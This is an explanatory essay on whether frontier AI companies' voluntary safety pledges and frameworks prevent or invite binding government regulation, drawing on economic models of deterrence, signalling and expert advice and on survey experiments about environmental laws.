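# Whether industry self-regulation of frontier AI developers forestalls government regulation

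## The question and the two opposing answers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2023 they have written their own safety rules and signed public pledges with governments. People who study regulation disagree about how this affects the prospects of binding law. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six US technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. That same day one senator's objection blocked an AI safety bill, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026), while other bills waited in committee.

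One answer is that the accord helps explain the missing statute, because an industry that acts together and polices itself removes the demand for law. Others hold that regulators have an opportunity to act when companies and their employees contradict one another in public, because outsiders then learn what the risks are and find allies who understand them. Some who accept the first answer welcome it and others are alarmed, so the dispute is partly about facts and partly about whether the missing laws would have been good ones.

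### From private promise to statute

Self-regulation means rules that firms set and enforce themselves, beyond what the law requires. Scholars often use the word more broadly. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, applied it to everything from private arrangements with no legal backing to rules that the state delegates and enforces. The narrow sense is more useful for asking whether self-regulation forestalls government regulation, because some of the rules Ogus includes already have the force of law. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI models while they run, also uses the narrow sense, with standards set by companies and enforced through reputation, contracts and pressure between firms.

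In frontier AI, self-regulation has mostly meant voluntary commitments and safety frameworks. A voluntary commitment is a firm's public promise to restrain itself, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The White House secured the first major set from 15 companies in 2023, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), and developers made more at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 is an early example. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues count both as self-regulation, along with industry forums in which developers coordinate their safety practices.

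Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces binding rules, and a government agency can reject or change them. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which makes rules for US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which argues for such a body for AI, lists its main features: every firm must join, the industry pays, and the agency can direct or veto what the body does. A brokerage cannot simply leave FINRA the way a developer can leave a White House accord.

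Other arrangements fall between self-regulation and statute. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes voluntary review by government from independent industry programmes, which have standards and outside evaluation. BBB National Programs is a self-regulation body, so it has an interest in the distinction. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes an arrangement closer to statute, in which governments set the goals, license private regulators, and require developers to buy oversight from them.

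| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What a firm risks by breaking them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Its reputation | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Joint voluntary commitment | Several firms, often with a government | Its reputation, pressure from other firms | White House commitments of 2023 |
| Independent industry programme | An industry body | Membership or certification | Advertising standards |
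| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, subject to an agency's veto | Binding penalties, with appeal to the agency and the courts | FINRA |
| Licensed private regulators | Government sets goals, private regulators work out the methods | Approval that the law requires | The proposal by Hadfield and Clark |
| Statute | The legislature | Fines, court orders, prosecution | The EU's AI Act |

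### What it means to forestall a law

Self-regulation forestalls a law when it prevents, delays or weakens one that would otherwise have passed. Delay matters more in AI than in most fields, because developers can release several generations of models while a bill spends two years in committee. Weakening is the hardest effect to detect, because the law still passes and only a comparison with an earlier draft shows what was removed. Even that comparison can miss cuts, since the sponsors may already have trimmed the earlier draft in response to industry promises.

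Self-regulation can also lead to government regulation, when legislators write voluntary rules into law. The signatories of the White House accord granted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Wong warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that companies draft their rules quickly and with their own goals in mind, and that legislators who lack technical expertise may turn these rules into law without the public ever having had a say in them. Whether such a statute strengthens or weakens regulation therefore depends on whether the legislature would otherwise have passed nothing or something stricter.

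Self-regulation forestalls government regulation, if it does so at all, by changing what voters and legislators want. This political effect is different from federal override, a legal effect in which a national law or order cancels existing state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a current proposal for federal override. The draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would cancel state laws on how developers build AI models for three years unless Congress renews it, but would leave states free to regulate how people use the models. A federal law that copied weak voluntary rules and cancelled stricter state ones would combine the two effects.

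### The first answer: a united industry removes the demand for law

The argument's first step is that legislators take up a risk when voters worry about it, and voters worry less when they see companies policing themselves. Research on other industries gives this some support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites one study in which people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of rules on petrol supply, and another in which people who distrusted industry were more supportive of limiting fossil fuel use. The pattern is less clear for AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation. Support was higher among people who thought AI risky and among people who knew more about it. If that holds generally, a pledge reduces demand for law only when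 it persuades people that the technology is safer, not when it merely improves their opinion of the companies. The number of companies may also matter, since it had more effect than how much they promised in an experiment described by the business school Stanford GSB (2019).

Next, a united industry can leave legislators short of expert support. A legislator who wants to regulate needs people who understand the technology to confirm that a rule is workable, and if every developer maintains that the voluntary arrangement suffices, most of the best-informed witnesses will oppose the rule. But unity works against regulation only when the companies agree on wanting less of it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what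 regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The industry was fairly united in asking for restraint, and President Trump dismissed the request.

The rest of the argument is that a law forestalled by self-regulation would probably have been bad. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives two reasons. Details of training and safety testing are either trade secrets or know-how that only insiders have, and a framework that suited OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Voluntary measures leave more room for trial and error. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that companies can pilot different approaches and keep the same ones across countries with different legal systems.

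In *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), the law professor Aram Gavoor welcomes self-regulation for reasons of this kind. He argues that government is weak: Congress is slow and factional, AI policy changes from one president to the next, states impose differing mandates, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies easier to challenge, partly because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Gavoor concludes that industry bodies will do much of the governing in the near term, and he wants them to have enforceable rulebooks, audits, and sanctions affecting membership, certification and market access. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors. Government could help by tying its own purchases to the industry's benchmarks.

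Gavoor makes the political argument that the threat of outside regulation shrinks when industries adopt "genuinely effective self-regulatory regimes". A City Journal contributor quotes this argument with approval, concludes that rival AI companies should start cooperating soon, and describes Gavoor's plan as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The plan is less of an escape than that, because it leaves room for Congress to codify the industry's rules later, which would also support a federal override where state laws conflict or go too far.

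Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, accept the same mechanism but object to the result. They write that self-regulation can "dampen political support for binding government regulation" and create an appearance of accountability with little behind it. (Freedman runs Fathom, and the article advocates licensed private verifiers as an alternative.) Wong reports a similar complaint, that companies use self-regulation as a front to avoid sanctions or to improve their image without changing what they do. *Beyond Training* gives a technical reason to think companies' promises are weak. It rates twenty governance mechanisms and finds that three cannot work under pure self-regulation, because outsiders have no reason to believe a company's assurances unless an independent party checks them.

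Gavoor and these critics disagree mainly over the word "effective". Gavoor expects the threat of legislation to recede when self-regulation works, while the critics expect it to recede when self-regulation merely appears to work. Companies can create that appearance with promises, which cost much less than audits. Who is right depends on whether voters and legislators can tell a good scheme from a weak one, which seems doubtful when AI companies keep most of their test results private.

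The early academic literature on frontier AI treated self-regulation as a starting point. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called it "an important first step" that would probably not be sufficient. They argued that voluntary standards and certification build the testing methods and organisations that a regulator later needs. EU product safety law, for example, has left technical specifications to standards since the 1980s. Schuett and colleagues argued that governments should go further because market pressure leads developers to underinvest in safety, accidents harm other people and may cost more than the developer can pay, and democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology this consequential.

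These reasons explain why law should follow, but they don't establish that it will. A first step can be the last if it satisfies the people who were asking for more. Law did follow in US finance, where Congress expanded the federal agency's power over the industry's own regulators in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in their performance (Cato Institute, 2026).

### The second answer: disagreement lets regulators act

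The two answers are compatible as causal claims, because if a united industry prevents regulation, a divided one should make it more likely. People who give the second answer think voluntary rules matter less than dissent by companies or their staff. Company dissent means a firm publicly takes a different position on regulation from its competitors. Staff dissent means current or former employees publicly contradict their employer on risk or regulation.

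Dissent is useful partly because regulators know so little about the companies. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to learn more through disclosure, reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. Until such channels exist, much of what outsiders learn comes from people who choose to speak. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, in part because "people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone within the decade. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that alarm grew after the resignation, while senators were negotiating a bill. A warning is more believable from an employee who gives up a job to issue it than from a company that gives up nothing. It is hard to tell how much the resignation influenced the senators, because the industry's leaders called for a slowdown within days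 of it.

Companies that disagree also supply expertise. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal rules, which gave legislators competing designs to compare. Self-interest helps keep such disagreement going. Thomas observes that a given rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will always gain from its enforcement. Thomas is writing about enforcement inside a supervised body, but the point applies equally to lobbying. A company has a motive to support a bill that would burden its rivals more, which is also a reason to treat its advice with care.

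Finally, a developer's support helps a legislator answer the charge that a rule would ruin the industry. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and outside auditing as measures that both large developers and safety advocates supported, and thought this part of the debate could move quickly. But Liccardo was describing rules that the big companies already accepted, and legislators may not have this help with rules the companies oppose. Open conflict among experts can slow a bill down, because it gives reluctant legislators a respectable reason to wait.

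### Why the answers are hard to test

Showing that self-regulation forestalled a law requires knowing what would have happened to the law if the industry had not regulated itself, and nobody can observe that.

No federal safety statute passed in the September when the White House accord was signed, but this alone does not show that the accord forestalled one. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported before dawn on the day of the signing that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. The accord was signed hours later, so it cannot have caused the standstill unless senators were already waiting for the meeting, which the news outlet Axios had reported on five days earlier. Two weeks before the signing, Trump had also suggested, according to Reuters, that he would not sign a bill with new rules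 for AI. A president who prefers pledges to statutes will tend to produce an accord and no statute, even if neither influences the other.

The threat of law can also cause self-regulation, so where the threat is strong, both self-regulation and law become more likely. Schuett and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments came after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* adds that effective industry programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to keep their members in line. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* found that peer pressure probably also encourages firms to join in small, similar and closely connected industries, a description that fits frontier AI fairly well.

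Suppose legislators have a 60 percent chance of regulating one industry and a 5 percent chance of regulating another. Firms in the first industry adopt a code in response, which cuts the chance to 40 percent. Firms in the second do nothing. An observer who compares the two finds regulation eight times as likely where firms adopted a code, and concludes that codes make regulation more likely, even though this code lowered the chance by 20 percentage points. The opposite error is also possible. If firms adopt codes only where legislators are already reluctant to regulate, the observer will credit the codes for a lack of regulation that was due to the legislators' reluctance.

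It is also too early to tell whether self-regulation has prevented a law or the law is just late. The first major AI pledges date from 2023, which leaves only three years of data. More than fifty years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the law that created the Federal Aviation Administration, a lag that City Journal cites as typical of new technologies.

Researchers can partly get around these problems with formal models and survey experiments. In a formal model, they assume a given threat of law and work out what firms and legislators would then do. This tests whether an argument is consistent and what it depends on, though the assumptions may fit Congress badly. In a survey experiment, they randomly vary how much self-regulation people are shown, so a threat of law cannot explain the differences in their answers. But the survey measures opinions, which are several steps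 removed from votes in a legislature.

Studies of older industries can examine laws that were actually passed, over enough years to see a delay end. But there are few cases, they differ from AI in many ways, and the ones people remember tend to involve a scandal. Internal documents can reveal why executives adopted a code, but a company can intend to prevent regulation and fail. For AI, comparisons between places may help most, because the same developers made much the same promises everywhere. If one government passes a law and another does not, the promises alone cannot explain the difference. They may still have delayed or weakened legislation in both places, which the comparison would not show.

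## What formal models predict about self-restraint and about disagreement

Economists have built separate formal models of self-restraint and disagreement. Some, writing mostly about pollution, ask whether firms can restrain themselves just enough that nobody campaigns for a law. Others ask how much a decision-maker can learn from expert advisers who have a stake in the decision.

### How restraint deters a law

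Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, base their three-stage model on the fact that political campaigns take money and effort. Firms first choose how much to restrain themselves, if at all. Citizens then see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the government imposes a requirement that reflects the pressure from each. If they don't, no law follows. Finally, the firms make and sell their product under whatever limits apply.

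Organising is hard for citizens because they have to find out how the harm affects them and which remedies would work, and then agree on a strategy with many other people. Firms are few and usually know what a rule would cost them, so Maxwell and colleagues set the firms' organising cost at zero. Firms can therefore offer citizens somewhat less than a law would, and citizens will accept it to avoid having to campaign.

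In a simplified version, which holds the content of the law fixed, firms deter the law when

B(R) − B(v) ≤ K.

Here v is the level of voluntary restraint, R is the level a law would require, B(x) is the benefit citizens get from restraint at level x, and K is the total citizens must spend on organising and lobbying to obtain the law. The left side is what citizens would gain by replacing the firms' restraint with the law. When that gain is no larger than K, a campaign isn't worth its cost.

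Suppose, with invented numbers, that B(x) = 10x − 0.5x², so each extra unit of restraint is worth less than the one before. If the law requires R = 10, the level citizens like best, it is worth 50 to them. If a campaign costs K = 8, firms must offer restraint worth at least 42, and the smallest v that achieves this is 6.

| Cost of a campaign, K | Least restraint that deters the law, v | Benefit to citizens, B(v) |
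|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 48 |
| 8 | 6 | 42 |
| 18 | 4 | 32 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the subject is obscure and a campaign costs 18, firms can stop at a self-restraint level of 4. After an accident, when people are already informed and angry, the campaign cost K might fall to 2, and firms would have to go up to 8. If K is 50, firms can do nothing and still face no law. The industries that restrain themselves most are therefore closest to regulation. Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this pattern in data on toxic releases.

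The example also suggests why laws tend to follow scandals. When firms have settled at v = 6, citizens could gain 8 from legislation, which is no more than a campaign for it would cost. If an accident cuts that cost to 2 overnight, a campaign is worthwhile until the firms reach v = 8. If they need a year to tighten their practices, they may be too late to prevent legislation.

### Who gains when the law never comes

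Firms gain whenever they choose to deter a law, because they could have fought it instead. In the simplified example, citizens only break even. A law worth 50 that costs 8 to obtain leaves them with 42, the same as they get from restraint at v = 6.

Citizens fare better in the original model, because there a law adds to whatever firms already do. Citizens who already have some protection care less about getting more, so they spend less on lobbying, while firms that have already made the cheap changes lobby harder against the expensive ones. The law then adds less than it would have without voluntary restraint, but the reduction is smaller than the amount firms volunteered, so total restraint rises. A weaker statute can therefore accompany stronger protection, which makes it harder to measure forestalling by comparing the texts of bills.

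Citizens would therefore rather fight a restrained industry than an unrestrained one, since they would get more protection and spend less to get it. To keep them out of politics, firms must make staying out at least as good for them as fighting the restrained industry. Citizens who stay out are then better off than if firms had promised nothing and a law had followed. Maxwell and colleagues prove this on the condition that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

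Their proof also holds the cost of organising, K, constant, and critics of self-regulation in AI worry about that cost. Suppose an industry's pledge convinces journalists and donors that the problem is under control, so that K rises from 8 to 18. Firms can now deter the law with v = 4, and citizens get 32 instead of 42. Self-regulation then makes citizens worse off, even though they still choose sensibly given the new cost. Hadfield and Freedman's complaint that self-regulation dampens support for law amounts to a claim that pledges raise K.

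Even the favourable result compares voluntary restraint only with the law that lobbying would have produced. Maxwell and colleagues find that this law would be too weak, because each citizen ignores how their lobbying benefits everyone else, and citizens far outnumber firms. Voluntary restraint may be closer to the ideal level than that law, or further from it. For AI, the law could fall far short of the ideal, since many of the people a serious accident would harm live in other countries and take no part in the lobbying.

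Making it easier for citizens to campaign doesn't always produce more restraint either. In the full model, a law adds to whatever restraint firms have volunteered, so keeping well-organised citizens quiet may take a promise of more restraint than the law would have required had firms promised nothing. Firms then stop volunteering restraint and fight politically instead. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be careful about subsidising consumer groups, because the result may be a costly political fight in place of a voluntary arrangement that suited both sides better. That conclusion seems less relevant where firms offer very little to begin with.

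### What happens when one firm leaves

Suppose the industry consists of five equal firms, each at v = 6, with K = 8, and citizens care about the average v. If one firm drops to zero, the average falls to 4.8, which is worth about 36.5 to citizens. A law would bring them another 13.5, which is more than the campaign costs, so they campaign and the law passes. The other four firms could prevent this by each rising to 7.5, which would restore the average to 6. If a second firm also dropped to zero, the remaining three would each have to reach 10, and they would gain nothing by avoiding the law.

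A firm that leaves to save money is a free rider, meaning it benefits from the industry's good name without paying to earn it. In the simplified example, leaving looks like a mistake, because the firm ends up under a law requiring 10 when it could have stayed at 6. In the full model, leaving can make sense, because rivals' restraint has already reduced what the law will require, and the free rider benefits without having contributed. A real firm might also expect its competitors to make up for its absence, or expect Congress to take several years to pass a law.

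Firms can deter a law without an agreement among themselves. A firm may keep up its share of the restraint if it knows that a law would otherwise pass. But Maxwell and colleagues show that firms can sustain less restraint separately than together, so acting separately deters laws only where campaigning for them is fairly expensive. They therefore favour an antitrust policy that lets competitors agree on voluntary pollution limits, and Gavoor wants the same kind of permission for AI companies. The number of firms has no clear effect in their model, because a larger group has more free riders but may also face a weaker law.

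Assuming that citizens care about the average is generous for frontier AI. If a single badly secured model could cause a catastrophe, citizens should judge the industry by its least careful developer. One firm at zero then lowers the relevant v from 6 to zero, whatever the other four do. It would be very hard for a voluntary scheme that left out any developer to satisfy a sensible public.

### When restraint brings regulation closer

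Maxwell and colleagues assume that everyone knows what restraint costs, but legislators often don't. They may not regulate because they fear a rule would ruin the industry. A firm that restrains itself gives them evidence that the industry can afford the rule.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, describes two firms that can use either a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. Both firms know whether the extra cost is low or high, but the government does not. The firm with an advantage in using the clean technology adopts it before the law requires it to. The government infers that compliance is cheap and requires both firms to use the clean technology. The first firm's costs go up, but its rival's go up more, so the first firm wins customers. Salop and Scheffman had described this strategy of raising rivals' costs in 1983 and mentioned regulation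 as one way to do it.

In one of Denicolò's numerical cases, when the clean technology costs the leader nothing extra, a law raises the leader's profit by 56 percent and cuts the rival's by 75 percent. The leader could not persuade the government just by saying that compliance is cheap, because it would want the law, and so make that claim, whether or not it was true. Adopting the technology early is convincing because it would cost the leader money if compliance were expensive.

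Denicolò states several conditions for this result. The leader must gain from a law even though its own costs rise. The law must be worth having only if compliance is cheap, and the government must be pessimistic enough about compliance costs that it would not otherwise pass it. The leader must also care enough about profits after the law to bear the expense of adopting the clean technology early. If it cares about them very much, it will sometimes adopt the technology even when compliance is expensive. Adoption is then a less reliable signal that compliance is cheap, and the government can pass a law that does more harm than good.

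Two cases fit the signalling model fairly well. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline, asked California to base its standards on it, and supported rules that the industry association strongly opposed. In the mid-1980s DuPont broke with an alliance of producers of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits. Its patents on substitutes gave it substantial market power once the limits came. These cases also suggest that lobbying can help distinguish the two motives, since a firm that is signalling may lobby for a law, while firms that restrain themselves to deter it would all prefer that it never passed.

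Self-restraint can also lead regulators to demand more of a firm. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) considered regulators who can ask more of firms that appear greener. If voluntary action fails to deter regulation, the firm that volunteered most faces the strictest requirements, so firms may hide how much they could do. An AI developer that publishes an ambitious safety test runs a similar risk, because an agency could later make the test compulsory for that developer and ask less of a competitor that never built one.

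Activists can make use of a firm's interest in burdening its rivals. In a model by Lyon and Salant that Egorov and Harstad summarise, activists force individual firms to restrain themselves in order to change how those firms lobby afterwards. A company that has already paid to cut its emissions would like its competitors to pay too, so it may support a law it used to oppose. A voluntary commitment that only some AI developers honour could likewise lead those developers to support a law that binds the others.

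Whether restraint deters or invites a law thus depends on why legislators had not yet passed one. If voters were about to demand a law, a pledge may satisfy them. If legislators already wanted a law but feared its cost, a pledge that every major developer can keep while continuing to grow removes their best reason to wait. An industry can't easily reassure voters without also showing legislators that developers can accept limits and still grow, because both groups see the same published safety framework.

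### Delay while each side waits for the other

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a firm and a regulator that can each act at any moment. The firm would most like to do nothing, but it prefers self-regulation to public regulation, which brings paperwork and inspections. The regulator also prefers self-regulation because it saves administrative costs. The firm would go first if the regulator were certain to act soon, but the regulator would wait if the firm were certain to go first, so the only stable outcome is one in which neither can predict when the other will act.

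Each side acts just often enough to keep the other willing to wait. The firm restrains itself at a rate of r(s − q)/q per year, and the regulator steps in at a rate of rc/k per year. Here r is the discount rate, c is the firm's yearly cost of restraint, and k is the firm's extra yearly cost under public regulation. For the regulator, s is the yearly value of restraint and q is the yearly cost of administering a rule.

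With invented values of r = 0.05, s = 10, c = 4, k = 2 and q = 2, the firm's rate is 0.2 and the regulator's is 0.1. The average wait until one of them acts is 3.3 years, and a third of cases end in public regulation. If the rule becomes more expensive to administer and q rises to 5, the firm's rate falls to 0.05. The average wait doubles to 6.7 years, and two thirds of cases end in public regulation. Higher administrative costs make public regulation come later but also make it more likely, because a regulator facing high costs is willing to wait even for a firm that is slow to act.

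If self-regulation were impossible, the regulator would have acted at once, so here the mere possibility delays the law. The delay cancels everything the regulator might have saved, while the firm gains and activists lose. An active regulator also changes the effect of boycotts, which then make public regulation more likely but don't make the firm restrain itself any sooner. Egorov and Harstad mention the long boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula, which led to government intervention but no credible voluntary change.

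The model fits AI best where a regulator can impose rules on its own authority. A US senator who wants to regulate AI usually needs the votes of fifty-nine colleagues and the president's signature, so the threat of regulation that prompts the firm to act may be much weaker than Egorov and Harstad assume.

### What one biased adviser can tell a legislator

In the models so far, disagreement among firms matters mainly because it produces free riders or rivals who want a law. The argument for disagreement as a source of information comes from a different model, in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where an informed adviser and a decision-maker want somewhat different things. Economists call their exchange cheap talk, because the adviser gives up nothing to send a message and the decision-maker cannot check it.

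Suppose, again as an illustration, that how much freedom developers can safely have is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants a rule that allows exactly this amount. A company knows the number but wants 0.1 more freedom than is safe. Each loses the square of the distance between the rule and the level it wants.

The company can't credibly report the exact number. If the legislator believed exact reports, a company that knew the answer was 0.5 would report 0.6, and a legislator who understood this would stop believing them. But the company can credibly say which of two ranges the number lies in. Suppose the ranges meet at t. On hearing "low" the legislator chooses the middle of the lower range, t/2, and on hearing "high" the middle of the upper one, (1 + t)/2. The company has no reason to misreport the range if a company at exactly t, which wants t +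 0.1, is equally happy with either rule. That requires t + 0.1 to be midway between the two rules, so t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

The legislator therefore sets the rule at 0.15 or at 0.65. The average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the legislator had no advice and always chose 0.5. A third range is impossible at this bias, according to the general equation in *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on cheap talk (Wolitzky, 2024). Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges are impossible and the company's statements carry no information.

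A company's admission that very little freedom is safe is more useful than its reassurance that more freedom is safe. The admission narrows the truth to the lowest 30 percent of the scale, while the reassurance covers the other 70 percent. The admission is also more useful because it leads to a rule the company would usually like to avoid.

The company also suffers from the mistrust. Wolitzky shows that with these preferences both sides lose from the remaining uncertainty, so both would prefer more precise communication if they could have it. This gives developers a selfish reason to accept audits, since a result that outsiders can check is no longer cheap talk. A warning from an employee who resigns to give it is not cheap talk either.

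### What a second adviser adds

In *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, hearing both is never better than hearing one. Two companies that both want looser rules have little reason to correct each other's exaggerations. Consulting a less biased company does help. In the illustration, replacing the company with one that wants only 0.05 too much freedom allows it to credibly report three ranges and cuts the squared error from 0.031 to 0.016. A legislator facing five companies that all want looser rules should look for the one whose interests are closest to the public's and need not count how many agree with it.

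Consulting a second expert with the opposite bias always helps. If a company exaggerates how much freedom is safe, someone who wants tighter rules has a motive to expose it, and the company can expose exaggeration in the other direction. The whole truth still can't come out if each expert speaks only once, but it may in a longer debate where the first can rebut the second. This is an argument for hearings over written submissions.

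This means a firm that wants to burden its rivals can still help a legislator. Its advice is biased towards strictness and deserves no more trust on its own than anyone else's. But if a competitor wants no rule, the two firms have the opposing interests that Krishna and Morgan found useful. A legislator loses that benefit by dismissing the first firm's advice as selfish or by adopting its proposal without hearing the competitor.

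Public disagreement is a poor measure of how much legislators are learning, though, because an expert who expects to be contradicted may tell the truth from the start. Wolitzky describes an extreme version in which the decision-maker asks two experts separately and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both of them hate. Both then report honestly and agree. When companies agree in public, an outsider may not be able to tell whether they are all telling the truth under pressure or have settled on the same story.

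Real legislation also involves several issues at once. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that with more than one issue and more than one expert, full honesty is generally possible even when the experts' interests are very far from the decision-maker's. Legislators can use this result by asking each expert about the issues on which its interests don't distort its answers, rather than for an overall opinion of a bill. A developer that publishes its model weights may be a bad witness on whether to restrict publication but a good one on what safety testing costs. A closed competitor might be a good witness on publication but a bad one on testing costs, if it already runs tests that would burden others.

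### How well the assumptions fit AI

Most of these results assume that the experts know the answer. AI developers know more than legislators about their own systems, but they don't know how likely a catastrophe is or how well their safeguards will work on models they haven't built. Two honest experts can therefore disagree, and a legislator cannot tell whether one is biased or mistaken. Carrying out the extreme threat that Wolitzky describes would then punish experts for honest disagreement.

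Lu (2017) examined which results still hold if experts may observe the truth with some error. Two or more experts no longer reveal everything, and a decision-maker again learns only which range the truth lies in. The decision-maker still does best by consulting experts whose biases are small and opposite. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) finds that, in its model, a decision-maker cannot fully learn the truth no matter how many advisers there are. A senator may therefore learn less from a letter with a thousand signatures than from a careful exchange between two people who disagree slightly.

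Knowledge about AI is also scattered. One team knows how a model behaved in testing, another knows how easily someone could steal it, and a competitor knows whether the same problem appears elsewhere. Feddersen and Gradwohl, in *Decentralized Advice*, study advisers who each hold part of the relevant information. In their model, a single listener learns nothing from the advisers, but several listeners together can learn everything. If that result applies to AI, private briefings to one agency are a poor substitute for testimony that legislators, state governments and foreign regulators can all hear.

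Collusion is a more serious problem, and the two bodies of theory have opposite implications for whether firms should coordinate. Coordination helps firms sustain restraint because it controls free riders, but it also lets them agree on what to tell the government, which destroys the benefit of consulting them separately. An industry forum where developers meet to set safety standards could have both effects. Antitrust permission that covered safety practices but not joint lobbying would reduce the conflict, though companies that write a standard together will probably still describe it to legislators in similar terms.

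Dissent can also lower K, the cost of a campaign in the deterrence model. Much of that cost comes from finding out what the harm is and which remedy would work, so a company or employee who explains this in public reduces it for everyone. If K falls from 8 to 2, firms must raise their restraint from 6 to 8 or face a law. Dissent could thus produce better self-regulation and no statute, a possibility that supporters of the second answer tend to overlook. For dissent to lead to a law, it must come faster than the industry can respond or convince people that the industry's response is inadequate.

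The deterrence model's results also depend on citizens seeing v and on firms being unable to reverse it. Maxwell and colleagues assume that restraint is binding, for instance because a firm has built it into its plant. A developer, by contrast, can quickly rewrite a safety framework. It could wait until a campaign has disbanded and then relax its policy, knowing that citizens would have to organise all over again.

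Citizens and regulators also struggle to judge depth, meaning how far a voluntary scheme goes beyond existing law. If a firm promises a depth of 6 but delivers 3, citizens get a benefit of 25.5 while believing they are getting 42, and no campaign starts. *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman 2015) models a government that sets a standard but can barely enforce it, and an activist who may put effort into discovering what the firm did and publicising it. In this model, self-regulation depends partly on whether the activist thinks the search is worth the effort. With frontier AI, effort may not be enough, because the most informative tests require access that only the developer can grant.

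Breadth, the share of an industry's firms that take part, is much easier to see, because anyone can count signatures. Firms that understand this have a reason to gather many signatures for a shallow promise. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz used experiments on voters, activists and government officials to test whether such modest restraint reduces the demand for law.

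## Survey experiments and polls on whether voluntary action reduces demand for law

Malhotra and colleagues asked people whether they supported a strict environmental law, then described companies that had voluntarily restrained themselves and asked again. Both times, people could answer that the government should impose the ban or requirement, that it should not, or that they did not know. The researchers reported each group's overall support as a score from 0 to 100, and the drop between the two scores estimates how much the voluntary action reduced demand for the law.

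### Six laws and two levels of promise

The experiments covered six issues. In the first question about bluefin tuna, for example, respondents read that tuna numbers were very low but that a ban on sales would lead to job losses in fishing and restaurants. The follow-up asked them to suppose that tuna companies had agreed to stay out of some of the waters where the fish live. Malhotra and colleagues varied the scheme's breadth (whether all companies or only half had agreed) and its depth (how much the companies promised).

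| Issue | Strict law | Deep promise | Shallow promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 40% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 20% |
| Car fuel efficiency | At least 60 miles per gallon for every new car by 2020 | At least 50 | At least 40 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2014 | Labels from 2020 |
| Neonic insecticides, which may kill bees | Ban | Safety training for farmers, and no sales to those whose crops attract bees | Safety training only |
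| Plastic packaging for food and drink | Ban | 70% recycled content | 30% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds might be at risk | 60% fewer bird deaths | 25% fewer bird deaths |

In every case the law went well beyond even the deep promise. Malhotra and colleagues chose the levels by looking up what existing law required and what companies already did. Some of the shallow promises added very little. For example, federal rules already called for new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, so a promise of 40 was close to the legal standard, although it applied to every car rather than to the average.

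The researchers put these questions to activists, members of the public and government officials. Activists matter because, in the deterrence model, laws come from citizens who campaign for them. One activist sample consisted of 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a US bird conservation group, who had paid dues, given money or signed up for its political alerts. Another came from an online petition urging Congress to act on climate change. The researchers emailed 10,710 of the signers seven months later, and 1,722 responded. They also surveyed 1,708 members of the US public and two samples of government officials, with 923 and 608 people.

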